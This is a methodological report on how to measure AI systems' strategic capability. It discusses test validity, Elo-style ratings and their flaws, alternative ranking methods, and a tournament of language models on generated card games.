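# Measuring the real-world strategic capability of general AI systems

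## What strategic capability is and what a valid test of it requires

Strategic capability is the ability to reach one's goals when the outcome also depends on other agents pursuing theirs. Someone trying to get the last free room in a shared flat needs this ability, because other applicants want the room too and the current tenants have their own idea of a good flatmate. Solving an equation doesn't require it, because the equation does not react to the person solving it. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such decisions, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the strategic behaviour of AI systems as part of game theory.

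Much of the AI literature uses a narrower term, strategic reasoning. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to what others do. Strategic capability includes both this reasoning and its result, such as whether someone applying for a room gets it.

For a long time people had little reason to measure strategic capability in machines, because each program that competed with humans could do only one thing. Programs overtook the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) classes these as specialised systems, along with Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A poker program cannot play Go, but a large language model,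 which learns from vast amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language, can attempt all of these games. People and firms now use such models as agents that act on their behalf. Researchers have had them run small shops and trade in simulated marketplaces, and *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) describes growing interest in using them for military and diplomatic planning. Anyone who lets a model manage their money or negotiate for them would like to know beforehand how it will fare against someone with different aims.

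Researchers divide strategic capability in different ways and have no agreed list of its parts, but four abilities are worth distinguishing. Negotiation is reaching a deal with someone whose interests differ from one's own, as when a tenant asks for a lower rent at renewal, knowing that the flat stood empty for two months last time. Alliance-building is getting others on one's side and keeping them there. A parent who wants a crossing outside the school, for example, has to give other parents and the corner shop owner each a reason to come to the council meeting. Long-horizon planning is making choices now based on their consequences months or years away, while other people keep making choices too. A café owner who signs a five-year lease has to consider what a chain will do if the street gets busy. Adversarial reasoning is working out an opponent's next move while the opponent tries to work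 out one's own, as a penalty taker and a goalkeeper do.

An agent can have one of these and lack another. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested language models in bargaining over several issues at once. The models mostly worked out what the other side valued and responded to it, but did not consistently turn that knowledge into leverage. They lacked the ability to make concessions conditional on getting something back, over several turns. So a good score at reading opponents is weak evidence of bargaining skill, at least for the models in that experiment.

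### The situations a test can pose

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if the house takes no cut. In a general-sum game, the total can grow or shrink with the players' choices, so they can gain by cooperating as well as by competing. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tests language models on a version in which two players who both cooperate get 3 points each and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get only 2 points in total, while two cooperators get 6. Most real-life interactions are general-sum. In a rent negotiation, for example,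 landlord and tenant both lose if the flat stands empty.

Games also differ in what the players can see. In chess, both players see the whole position and every past move, so it has perfect information. Poker has imperfect information because some cards are hidden. Players have to bluff sometimes, because betting only on strong hands would reveal when they have one. One of the card games in *GENSTRAT* deals each player three private cards from a deck of eight and lets them peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. Players have to decide how much that information is worth, which they never have to do in chess.

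The last distinction matters most for tests that aim at the real world. In chess, and in the *GENSTRAT* games, a player picks from a list of legal moves. An action space is open when no such list exists. A negotiator can say any sentence, add a new issue to the deal, bring in a third party, stall, or leave. Pozniak and Sania take foreign policy as the extreme case because the state of the world has no fixed bounds, unlike the board game Diplomacy, and the players can even negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. They add that governments pursue several goals at once (security, legitimacy, money, re-election) and that nobody observes what would have happened under a different policy. A computer can calculate perfect play for a small zero-sum card game and measure how far a model falls short of it, but no such measure exists for a trade dispute, and evaluators have to decide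 what counts as winning before scoring a model.

### What makes a test valid

Strategic capability is what psychologists call a construct, and it cannot be measured directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea, defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows up in their test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its makers say it measures.

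Their worked example shows what establishing it involves. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Someone who only wants to predict sweating can use this correlation without interpreting it. But someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as that it might measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety questionnaire (0.68). They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, although they would if the test measured ambition. The case for anxiety rests on all of these results together, since none of them would settle the question alone.

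Cronbach and Meehl listed construct validity alongside predictive, concurrent and content validity. Later writers mostly treat construct validity as the overarching idea and the other three as evidence for it. Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a test measures strategic capability.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | For strategic capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the tasks cover every important part of the trait? | Two-player poker leaves out alliances altogether. |
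| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other tests of the same trait? | A model that outbargains other models should also bargain well with people. |
| Discriminant | Does the test measure something that existing tests do not? | A negotiation test that ranks models just as a maths exam does may only measure general capability. |
| Predictive | Does the score predict an outcome that matters outside the test? | A high game rating would have to go with, say, higher profits in a real market. |
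| Ecological | Do the test's conditions resemble the situations it stands for? | Real counterparts can lie, stall, call a lawyer or walk out. |

A test can predict real-world performance without resembling the real-world task, so predictive validity is distinct from ecological validity, though many arguments about games confuse the two. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care a great deal about a block test if its scores predict performance on the job. Poker looks nothing like a merger negotiation, but poker scores may still predict performance in one, and finding out requires collecting scores on both and comparing them.

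It is hard to find a second score to check a test of strategic capability against. Profit depends on luck and on who else was in the market, and a diplomat's success depends on who is judging. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem in psychiatry, where psychologists checked their tests against doctors' ratings that were often no better than the tests. They did not think the problem was hopeless. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their own sense of hot and cold, and thermometers then proved so much more consistent that they replaced that sense as the standard. A measure of strategic capability might earn trust the same way, but it would first have to agree with some measure or judgment that people already accept. And if two tests meant to measure the same trait disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether one of the tests is flawed or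 the assumption that they measure the same trait is wrong.

### How AI benchmarks have fared

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI developers use much as schools use exams. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the largest check on the validity of benchmarks so far. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned concepts whose meaning is disputed. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. The minimum needed for convergent validity is a comparison with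 other benchmarks of something similar, which 35.2% of the papers made.

These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The proceedings also stop at 2024, before most of the work on AI agents. A test that nobody has validated may still be a good one, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which also cites a review of 445 benchmarks, goes too far in concluding that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. Bean and colleagues, for example, judge GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, to be generally valid for school maths, but they object to treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

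In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same concept rank models more similarly than tests of different concepts do. For capabilities, they mostly did not. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. One widely used test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, probably because a model can miss its questions through poor reasoning as well as through bias. How a benchmark produces its score mattered more than its subject. When the researchers predicted how similarly two benchmarks rank models, a shared score format had twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138).

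For strategic capability, this is more a warning than a result, because Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark with more than one turn, which excludes games and negotiations. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a new test measures something separate. It is also a reason for caution when two negotiation tests agree and both were graded by a language model, because the agreement may come from the grader.

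Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried to show that the games in their benchmark measured more than general strategic competence, but later withdrew the claim. The benchmark used four games meant to test different ways of modeling other minds, plus a sealed-bid auction as a control, which requires strategy but little such modeling. In the first release, the auction scores hardly correlated with the rest (0.09 to 0.14), which they took as evidence for their claim. When they went back to the transcripts, they could not reproduce those figures. The corrected correlations, from six models, had absolute values of 0.34 to 0.43, and none was statistically significant. Six models are too few to settle the question either way, and many comparisons of AI systems include hardly more.

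### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and disposition is what it tends to do under a given prompt. A model that cooperates through fifteen rounds of the prisoner's dilemma gets the same score whether it is unable to work out how to exploit its partner or is able to but doesn't. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the term "propensity" for disposition. Its list of 28 propensities includes several that would affect the results of any strategic test, among them risk aversion, cooperativeness, competitiveness and Machiavellianism. It treats cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate propensities because an agent can be high on both, as good team players are.

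Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard model from psychological testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how steeply the curve climbs. More ability never hurts. For a disposition they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

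P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

θ is now the strength of the tendency, L and U mark the band within which the system does well, and A scales the peak to 1. In their example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, so both do worse on average than they could, even if both can calculate these averages. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capability and disposition together predicted performance better than either did alone. The improvement showed up mainly for the tendency to answer questions without the necessary knowledge, so how much disposition adds in strategic play is still unknown.

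In one of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games, a player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least as high, which the opponent can challenge. They described the same rules and payoffs in three wordings. With a low secret number, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under all three. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original wording and 65 to 67% under the other two. Someone who saw only the 8% figure would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini can hardly bluff. It is unclear what caused the jump, because the wordings differed in more than one way (e.g. only the original used the word "bluff"). A test of capability therefore needs several prompts and clear instructions to win. A buyer who wants to know how an agent will ordinarily behave needs a test of its disposition instead, run with the prompt the agent will actually get.

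### The model and the software around it

A test of strategic capability scores a model together with its scaffold, the software around it (prompts, memory, tools, planning steps) that turns it into an agent. A result reported as "GPT-4o-mini bluffed" therefore describes both. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used bare models that work from a script, with no added tools or reasoning steps. Such studies can understate what the same model would do inside a well-built agent.

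A routine setting can invalidate a measurement. Pechon-Elkins and Chun capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Kimi K2, a model that reasons at length before answering, used up the limit and returned nothing on 1,274 of its 1,280 turns in the bluffing game. The software substituted a default move that never bluffs, without flagging it. In the auction, the default was the theoretically optimal bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to bid perfectly. The other models' ratings in the bluffing game also rose by 43 to 176 points because they had won against Kimi K2's default moves.

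### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, solutions or outcomes in a model's training data or in sources it can look up. Tests based on famous games are highly vulnerable, because a language model's training text probably includes thousands of annotated chess games and many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma. A question about a past event doesn't test forecasting if the model can look up the outcome. Contamination can also happen more slowly. Bean and colleagues point out that when a field works for years to raise one score, its methods come to fit that test, even if no one trains on the answers.

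The usual remedies are to keep some items secret or to keep making new ones. Shadarevian and colleagues make new ones, using a program that generates the rules of card games no model is likely to have seen. They acknowledge that a new game rules out memorised solutions, but a model can still apply general lessons about betting and bluffing learned from its reading, and those lessons are part of what they want to measure. Human experts also draw on what they have learned, as when a chess grandmaster knows many openings by heart. Whether such knowledge counts as contamination depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, because memorised openings are a fair part of chess skill but don't help a tenant negotiate the rent.

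## What a game rating measures and how far it predicts

Most tournaments between AI systems report their results as Elo ratings. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and the International Chess Federation has used it since 1971. Each player gets a single number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If player i has rating rᵢ and player j has rating rⱼ, the share of the points that i should take is

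P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

With equal ratings, the power of ten is 1, so P is 50%. With a 200-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, so P is 1/1.316, or 76%. With a 400-point lead, it is 0.1, so P is 1/1.1, or 91%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

Only the differences between ratings matter, so whoever publishes them can put the zero anywhere. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets zero at the weakest model in each game, so a chess rating of 1,648 in its tables can't be compared with a club player's 1,648.

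In chess, ratings change after every game. A player's new rating is the old one plus K(S − P), where S is the actual result and K is a constant, often 16 or 32. Someone rated 1,600 who beats someone rated 1,800 was expected to take 0.24 points and took 1, so with K at 32 the winner gains 24 points and the loser drops 24. People who rate AI models often skip the updating and fit all the results at once, using the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each player a strength γ and sets

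P = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, since r = 400 · log₁₀ γ. A player ten times as strong as another wins 10 games in 11, which is the same 91%.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that, when all players meet equally often, this fit sets the ratings so that each player's predicted total of points equals their actual total. This explains most of the fit's faults, because the ratings don't depend on which opponents the points came from, and very different tables of results can therefore produce identical ratings.

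### Three things a rating leaves out

Ratings can mispredict results when players beat each other in a cycle, which mathematicians call intransitive. Suppose that among three players, Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock, each 90% of the time. Each player averages 0.9 points against one opponent and 0.1 against the other, for a total of 1 point from two games. Because the totals are equal, the ratings are equal, and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing, which is off by 40 percentage points each time.

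Balduzzi and colleagues tested Elo on a cycle that earlier research had observed among Go programs. The cycle involved an older program called Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions and the other a network that suggests moves. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position-judging AlphaGo against move-suggesting AlphaGo | 70% | 41% |
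| Move-suggesting AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against position-judging AlphaGo | 60% | 42% |

Elo can also mispredict results when there is no cycle. It fits three players exactly only if the odds of A beating B, multiplied by the odds of B beating C, equal the odds of A beating C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. The ordering is consistent, but under Elo the first two figures imply that A beats C only about 57% of the time. Fitted to these three players alone, Elo gives A about a 78% chance of beating C.

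That prediction also depends on who else is in the tournament. Lanctot and colleagues added copies of B, and with ten of them Elo's estimate for A against C fell to 63%, although neither A nor C had changed. Adding copies can even make Elo favour the player who usually loses. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) points out that a rock player will get a high rating if someone adds more scissors players. With the 90% figures above, one extra Scissors puts Rock 72 points above the average and Paper 72 below it. The formula then gives Rock a 70% chance of beating Paper, although Paper beats Rock nine times out of ten.

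A program's rating can change because the pool of opponents changes, even if nobody cheats. For example, a lab that enters five versions of one model adds near-copies to the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares game-playing programs, reports that the ratings of unchanged programs moved significantly when the set of opponents changed. It therefore gives Elo only as supplementary information and warns against comparing Elo figures across papers.

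A rating also ignores the size of a win, and for strategic capability this may be the worst of the three faults. Suppose two agents divide €100 ten times. One of them gets €51 in nine of the deals and nothing in the tenth. It has won 90% of the games, which is worth a rating lead of about 380 points, but it has earned €459 and its opponent €541. If talks collapse and both get nothing, the result is a draw, as if they had taken €50 each. Ignoring the size of a win doesn't matter in a zero-sum game like chess, where a win is all a player can get. In a general-sum game, it can reward an agent for reducing its opponent's payoff even when that also reduces its own. Plomecka and colleagues reduce every episode to a win, draw or loss, including their bargaining game and a poker match of 100 hands. The mathematics of ratings doesn't require this, and a rating model for negotiation can use the payoffs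 instead.

### How much the faults matter in practice

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including online chess, Go, professional tennis and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. For most of these sets, they computed ratings from some of the games, then checked whether adding those ratings to a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the remaining games improved its predictions of those games. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, the added ratings would contribute only noise. The test rejected the model in all eight sets.

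A test on 185,000 chess players will detect deviations from Elo's model even when they are too small to matter. Tang and colleagues compared how well several rating systems predicted each next game. Elo and its close relatives usually did better than the more flexible systems that can represent cycles. The predictions were scored by log loss, where lower is better and treating every game as a coin flip scores 0.693. In tennis, Elo scored 0.624, a version with several numbers per player scored 0.637, and a plain record of past results between each pair scored 0.682. Most pairs of tennis players have met rarely or never, and a system with more numbers to estimate needs more games.

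AI tournaments, by contrast, tend to have few players and many games. In the only such dataset that comes from a game, the card game Hearthstone, with 27 players and over 4,600 games each, the flexible systems did slightly better than Elo (the version with several numbers scored 0.685, against 0.690 for Elo). In Chatbot Arena, which had even more data per model, there was hardly any difference. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) also found Elo reliable. It consistently got close to the correct ranking with limited data, though a newer method beat it on results from Atari video games. So Elo seems to be a decent summary of who tends to beat whom, as long as nobody adds players to skew the ratings and nobody uses it to predict the winner of one particular pairing.

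### Repairs

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo to handle cycles. It adds to each player's rating a short list of numbers describing how that player's style interacts with other styles. On the Go programs, it correctly predicted the favourite in all three pairings. However, adding copies of a player to the pool can still distort the ratings.

Their other proposal, Nash averaging, deals with the copies. It can be explained with two managers who each send out one player without knowing whom the other will send. If one player beats everybody, both managers send that player. In the rock-paper-scissors pool, the only safe policy is to choose at random, with a one-third chance for each. Such a policy, which no alternative can beat on average, is called a Nash equilibrium, and a player's Nash average is how well the player does against it. If a second Scissors is added, the two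 Scissors split their third between them, Rock and Paper keep theirs, and everyone's score stays the same. A method with this property is called clone-invariant. However, the score is again a single number, so it correctly ranks the three as equals but doesn't show that Paper beats Rock.

Nash averaging can also rank agents on a set of tasks, with one manager choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks that are hardest for them. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) tried this on eight programs that had played 54 Atari games. The equilibrium put all its weight on four of the games, and four programs tied for first place. When they added a human and a program that moves at random, the result was a different four-way tie, again based on four games, only one of which was in the earlier set. Ignoring 50 of the 54 games seems a large sacrifice for protection against duplicates. Balduzzi and colleagues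 concede that the method reduces the control of the user, who may have good reasons to care about the other 50, and that its results depend on the quality of the data.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer voting. They treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combine the rankings with a rule from election theory. Scores in different games then don't have to be on a common scale, and some of the rules are clone-invariant. However, no voting rule without an element of chance can guarantee both that an agent that beats every other agent head to head comes first and that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the two sets combined. Like Elo, voting also ignores the size of a win.

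Ranking players by voting can predict game results better than Elo does, but this depends on the voting rule. Lanctot and colleagues took 31,049 online games of seven-player Diplomacy between people. They ranked the players using 28,049 of the games and tested the ranking on the other 3,000, repeating this with 50 random splits. Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a player beats head to head, did best and made significantly fewer errors than Elo, while Borda's rule made significantly more errors than Elo.

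Nash averaging only works for two sides with opposed interests, which excludes most of the situations this report covers. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends clone invariance to general-sum games with any number of players. Among the joint plans that no player would gain by leaving, the method picks the one that players would lose most by leaving. A strategy's rating is what a player would gain by switching to it from this plan, so the best possible rating is zero. Because the method uses payoffs, it can also account for the size of a win.

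A practical argument for all this work is that developers train their models to climb leaderboards. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who keep releasing whatever model would get the top rating. The models specialised in whichever skill the test questions overrepresented when they were rated by Elo, but stayed varied under an equilibrium rating. This is a toy simulation with invented skills, but the mechanism is plausible because Elo rewards average performance, which depends on what people put into the test.

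Marris and colleagues write that there is no general quantitative measure for comparing rating methods, so researchers list desirable properties and prove that their method has them. Those properties all concern the table of results. Duplicates shouldn't affect the ratings, and a strategy that does at least as well as another against every opponent shouldn't rank below it. The Diplomacy test goes beyond the table of results, but only to more games of Diplomacy. Applying all these methods to a table of chess results would produce several rankings of the players, but no information about how well they can negotiate a lease.

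### Outside the game

The rating of a system built for one game predicts little outside games because the system can't do anything else. AlphaGo, for example, can't take part in a rent negotiation. Engineers can train the same kind of program on another game, but the result is a new system that needs its own rating. The narrowness of such programs is therefore not evidence about how far ratings predict for general models, which can at least attempt both games and negotiations.

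Psychologists have also compared people's chess skill with their performance on other cognitive tests. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), 0.22 with general knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with mental speed. A correlation of 0.24 means that one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation with numerical ability was higher, at 0.35. The correlation with full IQ scores was only 0.10 and not statistically significant, but it was based on six results, and without one outlier from a group of elite young players it would have been 0.24.

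Chess skill had a correlation of 0.14 with fluid reasoning among ranked players, against 0.32 among unranked players. All the studies of ranked players measured skill by rating, while nearly all those of unranked players used a chess test. The best estimate in this research of the correlation between chess ratings and reasoning ability is therefore 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. Burgoyne and colleagues warn that the ranked players were unusually similar in strength, which lowers a correlation. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 148, where 200 is normal for the system. The textbook correction for this would raise 0.14 only to about 0.19. Age may also explain part of the gap between the two groups, because every adult sample was ranked and most of the young players were not.

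Psychologists have also studied whether learning chess makes people better at other things, which they call far transfer. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled 24 studies of chess lessons. Pupils who had the lessons scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher overall than those who did not, 0.38 higher in mathematics and 0.25 higher in reading. No study used random assignment and compared chess pupils with both a group doing another new activity and a group doing nothing new, so the extra attention that came with the lessons may account for some or all of the gain.

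Far transfer, meaning that learning chess improves other skills, is easy to confuse with predictive validity, meaning that a chess rating correlates with performance elsewhere. Someone choosing a negotiator needs only the correlation, which could exist even if chess improved no other skill, provided that the same underlying ability helps with both chess and negotiation. The correlations Burgoyne and colleagues found between cognitive ability and chess skill are consistent with a weak link of this kind, and they cite research in which cognitive ability is the best single predictor of job performance. However, they did not measure bargaining, alliances or careers, and the fact that cognitive ability correlates with both chess skill and job performance does not establish that the two correlate with each other.

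None of these numbers carries over to language models. Human chess players spend years on one game, and their skill owes a lot to that practice. A general model's rating could reflect broad ability more than a person's does if the model had no special training in the game, or less if its developers trained it on exactly that game, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

Testing whether a game rating predicts real-world strategic capability requires an outside criterion, a result that matters in itself and is measured separately from the game. Other agents with their own aims must influence that result, or it isn't a test of strategic capability. For example, twenty models with known ratings could each handle several hundred purchases of used cars from real sellers, with real money, and be scored on how much they saved their clients. The models would need the same scaffold as in the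 rated games. Researchers could then check whether the higher-rated models saved more.

Even if chess ratings clearly predicted how much AI systems save on cars, their discriminant validity would still be in question, because they might predict savings only through general capability. A chess rating is useful here only if it improves a prediction that already accounts for general capability.

The small number of models is also a problem. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. With 39, the number that Plomecka and colleagues rated, it has to reach about 0.32. Both thresholds assume that the models are independent, which several releases from the same lab are not. Restricting the comparison to the best models would make a link harder to find, for the same reason that it is hard to find among ranked chess players. A study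 of this kind could therefore easily miss a modest but useful correlation, so finding none wouldn't prove that games are irrelevant.

Playing more games cannot replace such a study. Plomecka and colleagues confirmed that their method of choosing matches gives nearly the same chess ranking as a full tournament, with under a quarter of the games. This makes the ranking more trustworthy as a measure of chess skill, but it does not show what else those models can do.

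## Tournaments across many games and the question of a single trait

If a model's chess rating didn't predict its results in other games, it would be unlikely to predict how well the model negotiates a lease. Tournaments in which the same models play many games can test whether results in one game predict results in others. But a model that does well in every game may be better at everything, including law and chemistry exams. If strategic ability is a separate trait, models' results across games should correlate more strongly than general capability can explain.

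### Fresh games from a generator

Shadarevian and colleagues first released GENSTRAT, their card-game generator, in May 2026 and later added newer models and further tests. The program assembles each game from modules such as betting rounds, auctions, card swaps and peeks at the opponent's hand. Each module has its own rule text, so the program can also write the rulebook. It discards games that play badly, such as those in which one seat wins more than 65% of the time under random play. Of 12,351 attempts, 2,000 passed.

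The results can be odd. In the eight-card game with the risky peek, the higher total wins. A king counts 13 but also takes 3 points off its holder's total, so it is worth no more than a ten. A pair of jacks is also worth more than a pair of queens. A player who bets on kings out of poker habit will tend to lose chips.

Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 games that differ as much as possible and scored them on five axes of complexity. They computed the scores by simulating play between simple programs, without language models. For each axis, the last column of the table compares the gap between the six best models and the three weakest in the third of the games that score highest on that axis with the gap in the third that score lowest.

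| Axis | What it measures | Gap on high-scoring games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State space | How many different situations the players can end up in | Wider by 1.7 chips per game |
| Temporal contingency | How much the best move depends on unseen cards and later play | Wider by 1.9 chips per game |
| Private information | How much players gain by taking their own cards into account | Somewhat wider |
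| Opponent dependence | How much the choice between moves depends on who the opponent is | Narrower |
| Precision | How much a small departure from the best move costs | Narrower |

The temporal contingency axis doesn't isolate planning, though its name suggests it does. A single bet on a hidden coin toss would get the highest possible score, because the best move depends entirely on something the player can't see.

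Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and the two models played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so neither could benefit from better cards. They had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know which model they were facing. The ranking uses chips won rather than games won, so unlike Elo, it accounts for the size of each win. This choice matters, since a ranking by games won correlates with the ranking by chips at only 0.77. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above average. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, came last at 2.56 below average, and the other ten ranged from 0.55 below to 0.64 above.

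### From one game to the next

If each model's lead over the others were the same in every game, one number per model would describe the whole tournament. The model-by-game interaction measures how much a model's strength varies from game to game around its average. With the effect of card luck removed, the variance of this interaction was 0.34 times the variance between the models' averages (95% interval 0.20 to 0.54), so the averages account for about three quarters of the two variances combined.

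Much of that comes from one bad player, Llama. Without it, the variance between the averages falls from 0.76 to 0.19, and the ratio rises to 0.65. The averages then account for about 60%, with an interval of 43% to 88%. A buyer choosing among good models would learn a fair amount from the overall ranking, but how much is uncertain.

Shadarevian and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden patterns behind many measurements. Psychologists usually apply it to people's scores on several tests. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single factor accounts for much of the variation, and many psychologists interpret it as general intelligence. The GENSTRAT analysis instead removes each model's average first, then tests whether the models' ups and downs across the 50 games share a pattern.

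One factor explained 38% of the standardised variance, while noise alone would rarely have produced more than 33%. A second explained 16%, which was within the range of noise. The first factor orders the games by how widely they separate models. On games that score high on it, strong models gain and weak models lose. It correlates with temporal contingency at 0.73. The 38% is not the share of performance that general strategic ability explains, because removing the averages took out most of that ability's effect. The pattern fits the idea of one trait that some games measure more sharply than others, much as a hard exam separates students better than an easy one.

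### Play against a perfect opponent

A ranking compares models with each other but doesn't show whether any of them plays well. For 27 of the 50 games, Shadarevian and colleagues could compute a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, and ten models played against it. The five frontier models broke even, at −0.004 chips per deal (interval −0.24 to 0.28), and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In tournament play on the solved games, GPT-6 Astra chose a move that loses nothing on average against the equilibrium 99.1% of the time.

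A player who breaks even against a perfect opponent can still lose to others. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses to anyone who notices the pattern. The models have a mild form of this weakness. At 91% of the points where the equilibrium requires a random choice, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all ten times. An opponent who knew this could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal in these games.

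Perfect play can also win fewer chips than another strategy would. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra worked out that a player holding the jack should bluff nine times out of 13. Llama called every bluff and took six chips each time, so GPT-6 Astra finished 0.95 chips below average in that game, although it ranked first overall. A person would probably have stopped bluffing Llama after a few deals, but the models had no memory of earlier deals.

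In a second experiment, models played against fixed programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. The description added 0.72 chips per game to their results (interval 0.19 to 1.30), which happens to equal GPT-6 Astra's lead over the average model. Knowing an opponent's strategy clearly helps, but the tournament hardly tests whether a model can work out that strategy for itself.

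### Games outside the generator

Shadarevian and colleagues checked the ranking on games further and further from the original 50. On ten fresh games from the same generator, strengths that they had predicted beforehand correlated with the results at 0.96. On ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. (These are correlations between rankings, so they ignore how far apart the models are.)

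Ten models then played six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game with a partly hidden board, a market where two firms compete repeatedly, and a negotiation over a four-part contract. Agreement with the original ranking was between 0.66 and 0.88 for each game, and 0.95 for all six pooled. The negotiation matters most here because it is a general-sum game in which the players talk. In it, agreement with the ranking was 0.82 for a model's own earnings but only 0.54 for the total value the two sides created. Card skill was more closely associated with claiming a larger share than with finding a better deal for both sides.

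### Holding general capability fixed

General capability could explain all this agreement. To test that, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated a partial correlation using LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena.

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have more of both. A partial correlation estimates how much of the link would remain among children of the same age. For measures x and y with z held fixed, it is

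r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Suppose age correlates at 0.8 with shoe size and at 0.8 with vocabulary. Age alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between shoe size and vocabulary. If the observed correlation is also 0.64, the top of the fraction is zero, and shoe size doesn't help predict vocabulary once age is known.

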